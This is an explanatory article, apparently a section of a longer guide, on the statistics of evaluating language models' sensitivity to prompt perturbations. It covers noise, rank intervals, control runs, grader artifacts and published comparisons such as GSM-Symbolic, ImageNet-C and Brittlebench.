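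Accuracy comparisons have standard errors of a similar size. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on many tests the standard error of the gap between two models is close to that of one model's accuracy, which is 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 items. An error of 2 points rarely matters for accuracy gaps of 10 or 20 points, which are common, but it can easily reverse the order of two models ranked by their drop in accuracy under the perturbation.

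Wang separates two sources of error. Data noise comes from having one set of questions instead of another equally good set, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Rerunning the same questions reveals only prediction noise. Suppose two models answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never vary their answers. Neither score would change on a rerun, but each would typically move by about 5 points on 100 new questions. Error bars based only on reruns are therefore too narrow.

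Averaging repeated answers still helps because it reduces the prediction noise, which Wang found was usually larger than the data noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy need to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and a paired test with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Collecting more answers per item can therefore substitute for writing more items, but only up to a point, because it doesn't reduce the data noise.

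### Intervals for ranks

With many models, an evaluator can use the bootstrap, which resamples the test items, to put an interval on each rank. For a test of 500 items, the evaluator draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Using every model's answers to both versions of each drawn item, the evaluator recalculates the drops, ranks the models, and repeats the process thousands of times.

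*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this method to leaderboards, resampling tasks instead of items, and records how often each model takes each rank. A model's rank interval is the set of ranks that covers, say, 95% of its resamples. Models whose intervals all share at least one rank go into the same tier. N would have the smaller drop in roughly four out of five resamples, which is too few to exclude either order, so both models would have an interval of 1 to 2 and share a tier.

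Resampling can make ranks look too certain when models are truly tied, because it treats chance gaps in the data as real. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) reports simulations in which bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Sensitivity rankings may well include ties, since a mild perturbation may have almost no effect on several models.

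*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes a safer method that counts significant differences between pairs of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce about two false differences even if all ten were equally sensitive. The evaluator therefore starts by tightening the threshold to limit the chance of any false difference. If two models then have significantly smaller drops than a given model, and three have significantly larger drops, that model's rank must be between 3 and 7.

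### Repeating the unchanged input

When a model's answers vary from run to run, some grades will change even if the input doesn't. If a model has an 80% chance of answering an item correctly, there is a 32% chance that its grades on two identical runs will differ. To measure how often this happens, the evaluator does a control run, repeating the unchanged test and counting the breaks and repairs.

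Suppose M's control run has 25 breaks and 25 repairs, while N always repeats its answers exactly:

| Items whose grade changes, out of 500 | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| With typos | 65 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| On repeating the original | 50 (10%) | 0 |
| Excess with typos | 15 (3%) | 55 (11%) |

Compared with the control run, typos affected N far more than M, even though N looks slightly steadier if the evaluator counts only the changes with typos. The control run also has sampling error, so an evaluator should repeat it several times if the excess over the control is small.

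Random variation makes the drop less precise but doesn't push it up or down on average, because chance breaks and repairs tend to cancel. It always raises flip rate and instability, where breaks and repairs don't cancel. A sensitivity ranking that uses either of these measures without a control run will therefore penalise models whose answers vary a lot between runs, whether or not the perturbation affects them.

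### Subtracting a noise floor

Zhang and colleagues correct instability for random variation in the following steps:

1. They ask each question 20 times on its own, and twice with each of ten irrelevant texts, which gives 20 answers with added text.
2. They calculate the observed instability from these answers.
3. They create an imitation experiment using only the answers to the plain questions. For each question, they draw one group at random to serve as the baseline and ten more to stand in for the ten texts, all from the same 20 answers.
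4. They calculate the instability of this imitation. Every answer in it came from the unchanged question, so any difference between the groups is due to chance.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have 1,000 imitations, and average the results to get the noise floor.
6. They subtract the noise floor from the observed instability.

The floor is highest for models that are often uncertain. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, its success rates in two sets of 20 answers will differ by 12.5 points on average even if the added text has no effect. If it always answers correctly, they won't differ at all. The correction can therefore change the order of models, as it did on MMLU-Pro:

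| | Observed instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 8.5% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Gemini has the lowest observed instability of the three models but the highest corrected instability. Even the corrected order is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the observed values overlap heavily (5.9% to 9.2% for Gemini and 6.8% to 9.3% for DeepSeek).

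Zhang and colleagues caution that subtracting the floor gives a biased estimate of the text's effect. It probably removes too much. When added text has a large effect on a question, random variation is as likely to shrink the measured change as to enlarge it, so little should be subtracted, but the floor still includes a full allowance for that question.

Their results for worst-tail degradation, the average fall on the 10% of questions that suffer most, show the same pattern. Using the same answers to pick the worst questions and measure their fall gives too high a result, because some of those questions are among the worst only by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used half of the answers to pick the questions and the other half to measure the fall. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the fall was 36.8 points with no correction, 26.2 after subtracting the floor, and 29.0 with split halves.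 The split-half figure was higher than the subtracted one in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. It may still be slightly low, since half of the answers will not always identify the right questions.

Split halves can also show whether the same questions change each time, which matters for studying individual failures. On GPQA, Zhang and colleagues found that the per-question changes in one half of the answers correlated with those in the other half at 0.89 for Mistral Large 3, but only 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b. A list of gpt-oss-120b's most fragile questions would therefore look quite different if someone repeated the experiment.

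### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

To build GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school maths problems from an older benchmark, GSM8K, and wrote 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the originals, and took this as evidence that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) challenged this well-known claim on statistical grounds in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeating the test with 20 of the models, all open-weight.

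The 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 100 problems, and a model that can't do one variant will often fail the others. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this with a mixed model, a statistical model that here gives each original problem its own level of difficulty:

log-odds of a right answer = overall level + difficulty of the original problem + effect of being a variant

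To estimate the uncertainty in the last term, they resampled the 100 problems 2,000 times, keeping each original with its variants, and refitted the model each time.

Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, but the change was significant in only 8. Testing 20 models at the 5% level would produce one false alarm on average even if none had changed. After a correction for this, only phi-2's fall, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

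Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a fall in accuracy need not mean that a model relied on familiar wording. Długosz and colleagues added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem and included the total in their statistical analysis. The difference in accuracy between variants and originals was then no longer significant for four of the eight AI models.

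Losing significance is only weak evidence that larger numbers explain a model's fall in accuracy, because the odds ratio may have barely changed. For gemma-2b, one of the four, the odds ratio for variants moved only from 0.42 to 0.49 while the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081, so larger numbers seem to explain little of its fall. They explain more for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio went from 0.33 to 0.59. A separate experiment suggests that arithmetic was phi-2's main problem, because its fall disappeared when it wrote Python code and the computer did the calculation.

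The re-evaluation doesn't show that the original decline was imaginary either. The average score fell by 5.3 points across the 20 models, and Długosz and colleagues tested each model separately, not the average. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, but this is weaker evidence than 19 independent falls would be, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be easier than their variants, nearly every model's score would fall.

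The results are a poor basis for ranking models by their drops. Mathstral-7B's drop of 6.9 points was significant, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's larger drop of 7.1 points was not, so a list of "significant" models does not separate sensitive models from steady ones. Mathstral's p-value of 0.042 implies a standard error of roughly 3.4 points. If that is typical and the errors are independent, the difference between two drops has a standard error of nearly 5 points. Apart from phi-2, the changes ranged from a fall of 8.5 points to a rise of 2.5, so the test could distinguish very few pairs of models.

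All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none is recent. Długosz and colleagues left out the original study's four OpenAI models and couldn't confirm that they had the same versions of the others. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to how sensitive current leading models are, but their statistical objections apply to tests of any model.

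### Choosing the best-scoring prompt as the baseline

Evaluators often try several wordings of a prompt and use the one that scores best as the baseline for the perturbation test. This makes the score likely to fall even if the perturbation has no effect. Suppose ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 82.3% on average. If the evaluator then applies a perturbation that has no effect, the expected score is 80%, an apparent drop of 2.3 points.

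Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Mohiyeddini warns that a before-and-after difference cannot separate this effect from real change. Similarly, the model at the top of a leaderboard is probably there partly by luck, and *SOTA or Luck?* uses resampling to estimate how much that luck inflates its score. In a sensitivity ranking, the problem is worst when models are treated unequally. If a developer tunes the prompt for one model and uses a standard prompt for the rest, the tuned model will tend to look more fragile.

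An evaluator can avoid the built-in fall by choosing the wording on one set of items and measuring the drop on another. If prediction noise is the main concern, it is enough to run the chosen wording again and use the new score as the baseline. Some studies have the same fault because they perturb only the items a model first answered correctly, so the baseline is 100% and the score can only fall. In the control run above, M lost 25 right answers without any perturbation.

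### When the grader causes the change

A grading program can mark the same answer right in one format and wrong in another. If it looks for a letter, it may accept "B" but reject "flexible", although both identify the right option in the question about skin. If a change in the prompt leads a model to write out the option instead, the model will look less accurate. Repeating the unchanged input won't reveal this grading error, because the format changes only with the prompt.

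In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared rule-based grading with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, rule-based grading used the option the model rated most probable instead of a written reply. Under this method, Gemma-2's scores on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, the lowest of the four open-weight models.

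They also ranked the models under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order every time:

| | Models | Rule-based grading | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made almost no difference on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the rules there already recognised equivalent ways of writing an expression. So good rules can work as well as a judge. GPQA rankings still varied considerably even when the judge was used. This may reflect real sensitivity to the template, or it may be noise, since the four models had similar accuracy and the test had fewer than 200 questions.

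Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the grading. Their conclusion is convincing for average scores and rankings, but less so for individual answers. They had people grade one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, and for Gemma-2 on GPQA the figure was 48%. Poor grading cannot explain those changes, because people read the answers. An evaluator who finds a large drop can do a smaller version of this check by reading the replies whose grades changed.

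## Comparing the two orderings in published results

To compare the two rankings, an evaluator lists the models from most to least accurate and from steadiest to most sensitive, and notes each model's place in both lists. Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well the lists agree:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For models A, B and C in the earlier typo test it is −1, because ranking them by drop in accuracy reverses their order by accuracy. A low or negative correlation is a reason to look further. The less accurate models may have had little accuracy to lose, the differences between models may be noise, or another measure of sensitivity may give a different order. The less accurate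 models may also really be less sensitive to the perturbation.

### AlexNet and ResNet on corrupted photographs

The two rankings already disagreed in tests of image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to photographs at five levels of severity. They scored each classifier against AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, in two ways:

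- corruption error = classifier's error rates summed over the five levels / AlexNet's error rates summed over the five levels
- relative corruption error = classifier's rises in error summed over the five levels / AlexNet's rises in error summed over the five levels

Corruption error measures a model's error rate on corrupted images, and relative corruption error measures how much that rate exceeds the model's error rate on clean images. Each is divided by the same quantity for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged each metric over the 15 kinds of corruption and reported it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 on both. Lower scores are better.

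JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error rate from 43.5% to an average of 60.7%, and raised that of ResNet-50, a later classifier, from 23.9% to about 46.7%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 46.7 / 60.7, or 77%. Its relative corruption error, which compares the increases in error, is 22.8 / 17.2, or about 130%, because ResNet-50 started from a much lower error rate and lost more accuracy.

The last column of the table comes from a companion test, ImageNet-P, which alters each photograph much more gently. The column shows how often a classifier's answer changes, again as a percentage of AlexNet's figure.

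| | Error on clean images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

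From AlexNet to ResNet-50, corruption error improved from 100 to 76.7, while relative corruption error got slightly worse, from 100 to 105.0. AlexNet ranks sixth of the seven models by corruption error and first by relative corruption error. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.18. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

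Converting the scores back to accuracy helps explain the disagreement. Averaged over all the corruptions, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 21.1%, and ResNet-50 from 76.1% to about 39%. AlexNet's drop is slightly smaller, at 35 points compared with 37. But AlexNet lost 63% of its right answers and ResNet-50 lost 49%, so ResNet-50 ranks ahead on relative drop. AlexNet also had less accuracy to lose, and under one kind of noise it was already down to 7.7%.

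The average also hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's relative corruption error was 62 for changes in brightness and 146 for images stretched out of shape. By this measure, the model did better than AlexNet on five kinds of corruption and worse on ten.

Ranking the classifiers by flip rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on clean images, with only AlexNet and SqueezeNet swapping places. AlexNet is the second least steady of the seven by flip rate, but the steadiest by the other measure. Some of this difference may arise because the two tests used different images, and the changes in ImageNet-P were gentler.

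Accuracy and steadiness can also improve together. ResNeXt-101, a larger and newer network, had the lowest error rate on clean images (21.0%), the lowest corruption error (62.2) and the lowest relative corruption error (80.1) in the table.

### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models by placing 10,000 tokens of made-up words, built from random letters, before each question. The two orderings disagree most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, one of the study's four benchmarks. The instability figures below have the noise floor subtracted.

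| | Accuracy without added text | Instability | Accuracy rank | Steadiness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.9% | 1.4% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 3.1% | 2 | 7= |
| Grok 4.20 | 9.1% | 2.5% | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.8% | 1.2% | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.5% | 3.1% | 5 | 7= |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.1% | 2.7% | 6 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7% | 0.8% | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 1.0% | 8 | 2 |

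The two steadiest models, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are the two least accurate. GPT-5.5 is the most accurate and ranks fourth for steadiness. The rank correlation between steadiness and accuracy is −0.47.

Noise could account for part of this. GPT-5.5's instability is only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4.1's, and the 95% intervals for the uncorrected values extend about 0.7 points either side for GPT-5.5 and 0.5 for GPT-4.1, so the data can't establish which model is steadier. The evaluator can be confident about their accuracy ranking, because their accuracies differ by 9.1 points on 500 questions, which is more than five standard errors.

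The floor effect that Zhang and colleagues suspect in GPT-4.1's results could account for more of the disagreement. A rough check is to divide each model's instability by its accuracy, which gives 26% for GPT-4.1, 17% for gpt-oss-120b and 11% for GPT-5.5, which becomes the steadiest of the eight. GPT-4.1's high stability rank therefore depends on whether instability is measured in absolute terms or relative to accuracy. The ratio isn't the share of correct answers lost, because instability also counts improvements.

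On the other three benchmarks, the two rankings agree better:

| | Range of accuracy | Rank correlation of accuracy and steadiness |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 51% to 70% | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68% to 82% | 0.17 |
| SimpleQA | 11% to 50% | −0.17 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4% to 13% | −0.47 |

Two unrelated rankings of eight models would have a correlation stronger than 0.74, positive or negative, only about 5% of the time. Only the correlation on GPQA is that strong, and it shows the more accurate models were steadier. Neither negative correlation is strong enough to show that more accurate models are less steady. The weak correlation on MMLU-Pro is unsurprising, since seven of the eight models scored within 7 points of one another and their accuracy ranks therefore mean little.

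Zhang and colleagues use SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to argue that a model can be both accurate and steady. GPT-5.5 answered 50.0% of the questions correctly with an instability of 2.4%, while several less accurate models were much less steady. Mistral Large 3, for example, had an accuracy of 28.7% and an instability of 9.6%. These results support the argument, but ranking by steadiness still puts a weak model first. The steadiest model on SimpleQA, again gpt-oss-120b, had an instability of 1.8% and the lowest accuracy, 11.1%.

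### When the hardest level asks for something else

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) alters the 100 school maths problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, each at five levels. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original problems and at the hardest level, along with three of the measures described earlier.

| | Original | Hardest level | Drop | Relative drop | Odds ratio |
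|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 65% | 33 points | 34% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 46% | 48 points | 51% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 41% | 48 points | 54% | 0.09 |
| phi4-mini | 72% | 41% | 31 points | 43% | 0.27 |

The smallest and least accurate model, phi4-mini, has the smallest drop in accuracy, and o4-mini's drop is 2 percentage points larger. By relative drop, o4-mini ranks ahead of phi4-mini. By odds ratio, phi4-mini is first again and o4-mini is last, because the odds ratio magnifies changes near 100%. Trying more scales will not settle which model is least sensitive, so the next step is to examine the task the models were given.

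Six of the seven alterations, including rewording, misspellings, irrelevant sentences and instructions that conflict with the task, leave the right answer unchanged. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to point that out instead of giving a number. At the hardest level, these problems rest on an impossible premise. phi4-mini scored 0.47 out of 1 on them. The other three models nearly always did the arithmetic anyway and scored between 0.07 and 0.08.

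That gap of about 0.4 is large enough to explain phi4-mini's lead. If impossible premises make up just over 5% of the tests at the hardest level, phi4-mini's advantage on them adds more than 2 points to its lead in overall accuracy. The true share is probably much higher, since Golsefid attributes the steep fall at this level to these problems. Without them, phi4-mini would probably have the larger drop of the two. Its score of 0.47 may also be too high, because the judge could give partial credit for a reply that expressed doubt or didn't address the problem.

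Results for each kind of alteration are more informative than the total. Golsefid reports each as an average weighted toward tests where more of the text changed. With misspelled and corrupted text, phi4-mini fell from 72% to 47% while o4-mini stayed at about 98%. With extra background material, phi4-mini rose from 72% to 78% while GPT-4o mini fell from 89% to 65%. A single sensitivity score would hide that phi4-mini is fragile to corrupted text and GPT-4o mini to extra background material.

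Golsefid calls this weighted average "Stability", but it is the share of altered problems a model gets right, so it measures the level of accuracy. A model with a low baseline will usually have low "Stability" even if the alterations don't lower its accuracy. The study's "Collapse Point" measures a change, because it is the first level of alteration at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's own baseline. Golsefid presents both as an advance on SCORE, a 2025 evaluation that reports a range of accuracies and a consistency rate but doesn't describe how a model fails.

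### Two kinds of reordering in Brittlebench

Brittlebench (Romanou et al.) reports large drops for GPT-5 and mentions its high baseline accuracy. The detailed results in the appendix don't support the explanation that GPT-5's accuracy fell further because it started higher. The average drop in this table is the mean of four drops, one for the most harmful perturbation in each of four groups.

| | Baseline accuracy | Average drop | Accuracy with typos | Accuracy with added quotation marks |
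|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 3.6 points | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 2.6 points | 74.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-8B | 78.5% | 6.6 points | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen-4B | 75.7% | 4.6 points | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 5.1 points | 64.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 4.2 points | 58.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 5.7 points | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 11.5 points | 34.2% | 21.9% |

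GPT-5's baseline accuracy of 74.0% is lower than that of all three Qwen models, including one with only 4 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so this is not the best it can do. Under these conditions, Qwen-4B has higher baseline accuracy and a smaller average drop than GPT-5, while Qwen-8B has higher accuracy but a larger drop.

Even the order of the average drops depends on weighting the four groups equally. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by up to 5.7 points for GPT-5, 0.6 for Qwen-8B and 1.2 for Qwen-4B. Padding the question with quotation marks, spaces or blank lines lowered it by up to 0.8 points for GPT-5, 16.5 for Qwen-8B and 7.2 for Qwen-4B. A company whose users paraphrase a lot should therefore rank these models differently from one whose software wraps questions in quotation marks.

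Across all eight models, the rank correlation between accuracy and steadiness is 0.67. The least accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, is also the most sensitive, the opposite of the pattern on Humanity's Last Exam. Its baseline accuracy was 43.5%, so it had many correct answers to lose. Some of its errors may also have come from the format of its replies. When the prompt included solved examples, its accuracy with quotation marks was only 10.7%, far below chance, which can happen when a grading program fails to recognise a model's answers.

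Romanou and colleagues also found that a single perturbation changed the accuracy ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A change in the accuracy ranking after a perturbation is different from a disagreement between the accuracy and sensitivity rankings. For models A, B and C, for example, typos leave the accuracy ranking unchanged, even though the sensitivity ranking is its reverse.

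A perturbation changes which of two models is more accurate when the model that starts ahead drops further than the other by more than its initial lead. Qwen-8B starts 2.8 points ahead of Qwen-4B, but quotation marks lower its accuracy by 9.3 points more than they lower Qwen-4B's, so it ends up 6.5 points behind. Differences in sensitivity matter most to a buyer in cases like this, because they change which model will give more right answers.

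The figure of 63% counts any change in the order, however small. With six models, swapping two neighbours still leaves a rank correlation of 0.94. If we average over the six benchmarks, using prompts without solved examples, only 6 of the 15 perturbations change the order, and each swaps one pair of neighbours whose baselines were within about 3 points of each other. Some of the swaps on individual benchmarks may be due to chance, since Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. Quotation marks and blank lines disrupted the order most, with average rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, while adding spaces around punctuation left a correlation of 0.91.

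### Is sensitivity a separate property?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* concludes that a model's consistency comes mainly from mastering a task, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately. The study tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. Each item was run in 24 versions that varied the wording, the number of solved examples, the amount of random noise in the prompt, and the temperature. An item counted as consistent only if the model gave the same answer in all 24 versions. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

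However, the 54 results combine very easy and very hard datasets. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB, which asks whether film reviews are positive, and 45% on GPQA. Readers can use the published accuracies to test how much combining them matters. About 87% of the variance in accuracy is between datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset.

Accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency across the 54 results, but most of that could come from every model doing better on easy datasets. Suppose all nine models were equally consistent on any given dataset, and consistency rose in a straight line with the dataset's average accuracy. Accuracy would then explain 87% of the variance, even though knowing that one model was more accurate than another on GPQA would not help predict which was more consistent. Differences between datasets alone could not explain more than 87%, so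 more accurate models must also have been somewhat more consistent within datasets.

The paper also uses results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. These results allow a more direct check because they cover 14 models on the same dataset. On WikiTableQuestions, where scores ranged from 62% to 92%, the correlation between performance and robustness was 0.98. On FinQA, a harder set of financial questions, it was −0.11. Most of that difference comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest accuracy of the 14 (4%) and the highest robustness score (0.63). Without it, the correlation on FinQA is 0.61.

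ToRR measures robustness as 1 minus the range of a model's scores across versions of an item, averaged over items, so a model counts as perfectly robust on any item it fails in every version. This floor effect weakens the link between accuracy and robustness on the hard tests that evaluators use to compare new models.

Rabanser and colleagues take nearly the opposite view for agents, treating reliability as independent of capability. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved much more. Their overall reliability score averages consistency between runs, robustness to perturbations, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success.

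Some of that lag could come from how the component scores are calculated. Outcome consistency treats success and failure alike, so it doesn't change when an agent's success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80%. But it makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so this can't explain much by itself. Each robustness score is perturbed accuracy divided by baseline accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that already keeps nearly all of its accuracy under perturbation has little room to improve its robustness score, however much more accurate it becomes.

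The two studies also make different comparisons. One mostly compares easy tasks with hard ones, using short answers. The other mostly compares newer models with older ones on the same long tasks, and measures things that a single answer doesn't have, such as whether an agent takes similar steps each time. A model could well be steadier on easy tasks than on hard ones even if successive models improved more in accuracy than in reliability.

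Comparing versions of the same model is a better test of whether gains in accuracy also make a model more stable. Zhang and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. This training raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but it also raised the model's instability from 6.7% to 8.4%. On the tenth of questions that irrelevant text harmed most, its average loss rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Qwen3.5-9B became 1.3 points more accurate, and its instability rose from 3.7% to 6.3%.

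Part of the increase may reflect confidence, because for these models Zhang and colleagues measured the probability assigned to the right option. If further training makes a model more confident, the same switch between answers changes that probability by a larger amount. Even so, the results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee lower instability.

Giving a model more time to reason, by contrast, reduced its instability. When GPT-4.1 worked step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3%. With a low level of reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.9% and its instability fell sharply. Accuracy and stability can therefore change in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on what changed in the model.

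### Comparing models with the same accuracy

The most direct way to separate sensitivity from accuracy is to compare models with nearly the same baseline on the same test, so that neither has more right answers to lose. The published results contain several such pairs:

| Test | Models | Baseline accuracy | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 94% and 94% | Items with the same answer in all 24 versions | 78% and 56% |
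| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large 3 | 31.0% and 28.7% | Instability | 2.3% and 9.6% |
| Brittlebench | Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-8B | 78.6% and 78.5% | Average drop | 2.6 and 6.6 points |
| ImageNet-C | DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 | 77.1% and 77.1% | Relative corruption error | 84.6 and 88.6 |

The first pair comes from *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, which acknowledges that models can differ in robustness even when they perform similarly. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The 22-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

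But the measure exaggerates the gap's practical effect. One odd answer in 24 makes an item inconsistent, so 22 odd answers out of 2,400, less than 1% of gpt-oss-20b's answers, could produce the whole difference. That is how the two models can differ so much in consistency and so little in accuracy. The paper also reports a 40-point gap between them on MMLU, but gpt-oss-120b was 6 points more accurate there, so that comparison doesn't isolate robustness.

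The SimpleQA pair is stronger evidence of a difference that users would notice. On the 10% of questions that irrelevant text harmed most, measured with split halves, GPT-5.4 lost 10.7 points (95% interval 5.5 to 16.6) and Mistral Large 3 lost 58.0 (41.1 to 71.4). Neither model used reasoning, so a difference in reasoning use does not explain the gap.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-8B differ in sensitivity mainly on the padding group, where accuracy dropped by 1.9 points for Claude and 16.5 for Qwen-8B, with intervals that don't overlap. Most of Qwen-8B's drop in that group came from quotation marks. Extra spaces had no effect on its average accuracy, and blank lines lowered it by only 1.6 points. On changes to words, such as typos, the drops were 6.5 points for Claude and 8.5 for Qwen-8B, with intervals that overlap almost completely. The evidence supports the claim that Qwen-8B is sensitive to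 quotation marks, but not that it is more sensitive than Claude in general.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in instability. On GPQA, GPT-5.5, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.4 all scored between 63% and 64%, but their instability was 4.9%, 1.2% and 6.2%. gpt-oss-120b's reasoning can't be switched off, so it reasoned a little before each answer, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Because reasoning makes other models steadier, gpt-oss-120b's low instability shouldn't be credited to its design or training alone. With only 190 questions, each accuracy also has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the models' true accuracies may differ more than their scores do.

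An evaluator can reduce these problems by giving every model the same reasoning setting where possible, and by using one set of runs to find models with similar accuracy and another to measure their drops. If too few models have similar accuracy, the evaluator can compare effective robustness instead.

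## Reporting accuracy and sensitivity together

Models with matching accuracy are hard to find, so an evaluator usually has to report both each model's accuracy and its sensitivity to the perturbation, in enough detail for readers to weigh the two. The evaluator can get all the necessary data from three runs of each model, one on the original test, one on the perturbed test and a repeat of the original.

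### A minimum report

Three invented models, R, S and T, answer 1,000 four-option questions with and without typos. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 90% (88 to 92) | 84% (82 to 86) | 31% (28 to 34) |
| Accuracy with typos | 80% (78 to 82) | 83% (81 to 85) | 31% (28 to 34) |
| Drop, in points | 10.0 (7.6 to 12.4) | 1.0 (−0.4 to 2.4) | 0.0 (−0.7 to 0.7) |
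| Right answers broken | 130 of 900 (14.4%) | 30 of 840 (3.6%) | 6 of 310 (1.9%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 160 (12.5%) | 6 of 690 (0.9%) |
| Flips among items wrong both times | 20 of 70 (29%) | 14 of 140 (10%) | 7 of 684 (1%) |
| Grades changed by typos | 16.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Grades changed on repeating the original | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

*Chance level: 25%. Perturbation: two adjacent letters swapped in three words of each question, with the same misspelled text for every model.*

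R has the highest baseline accuracy, S has the highest accuracy with typos, and T has the smallest drop. If a report included only one of these rows, the top model would depend on which row it included.

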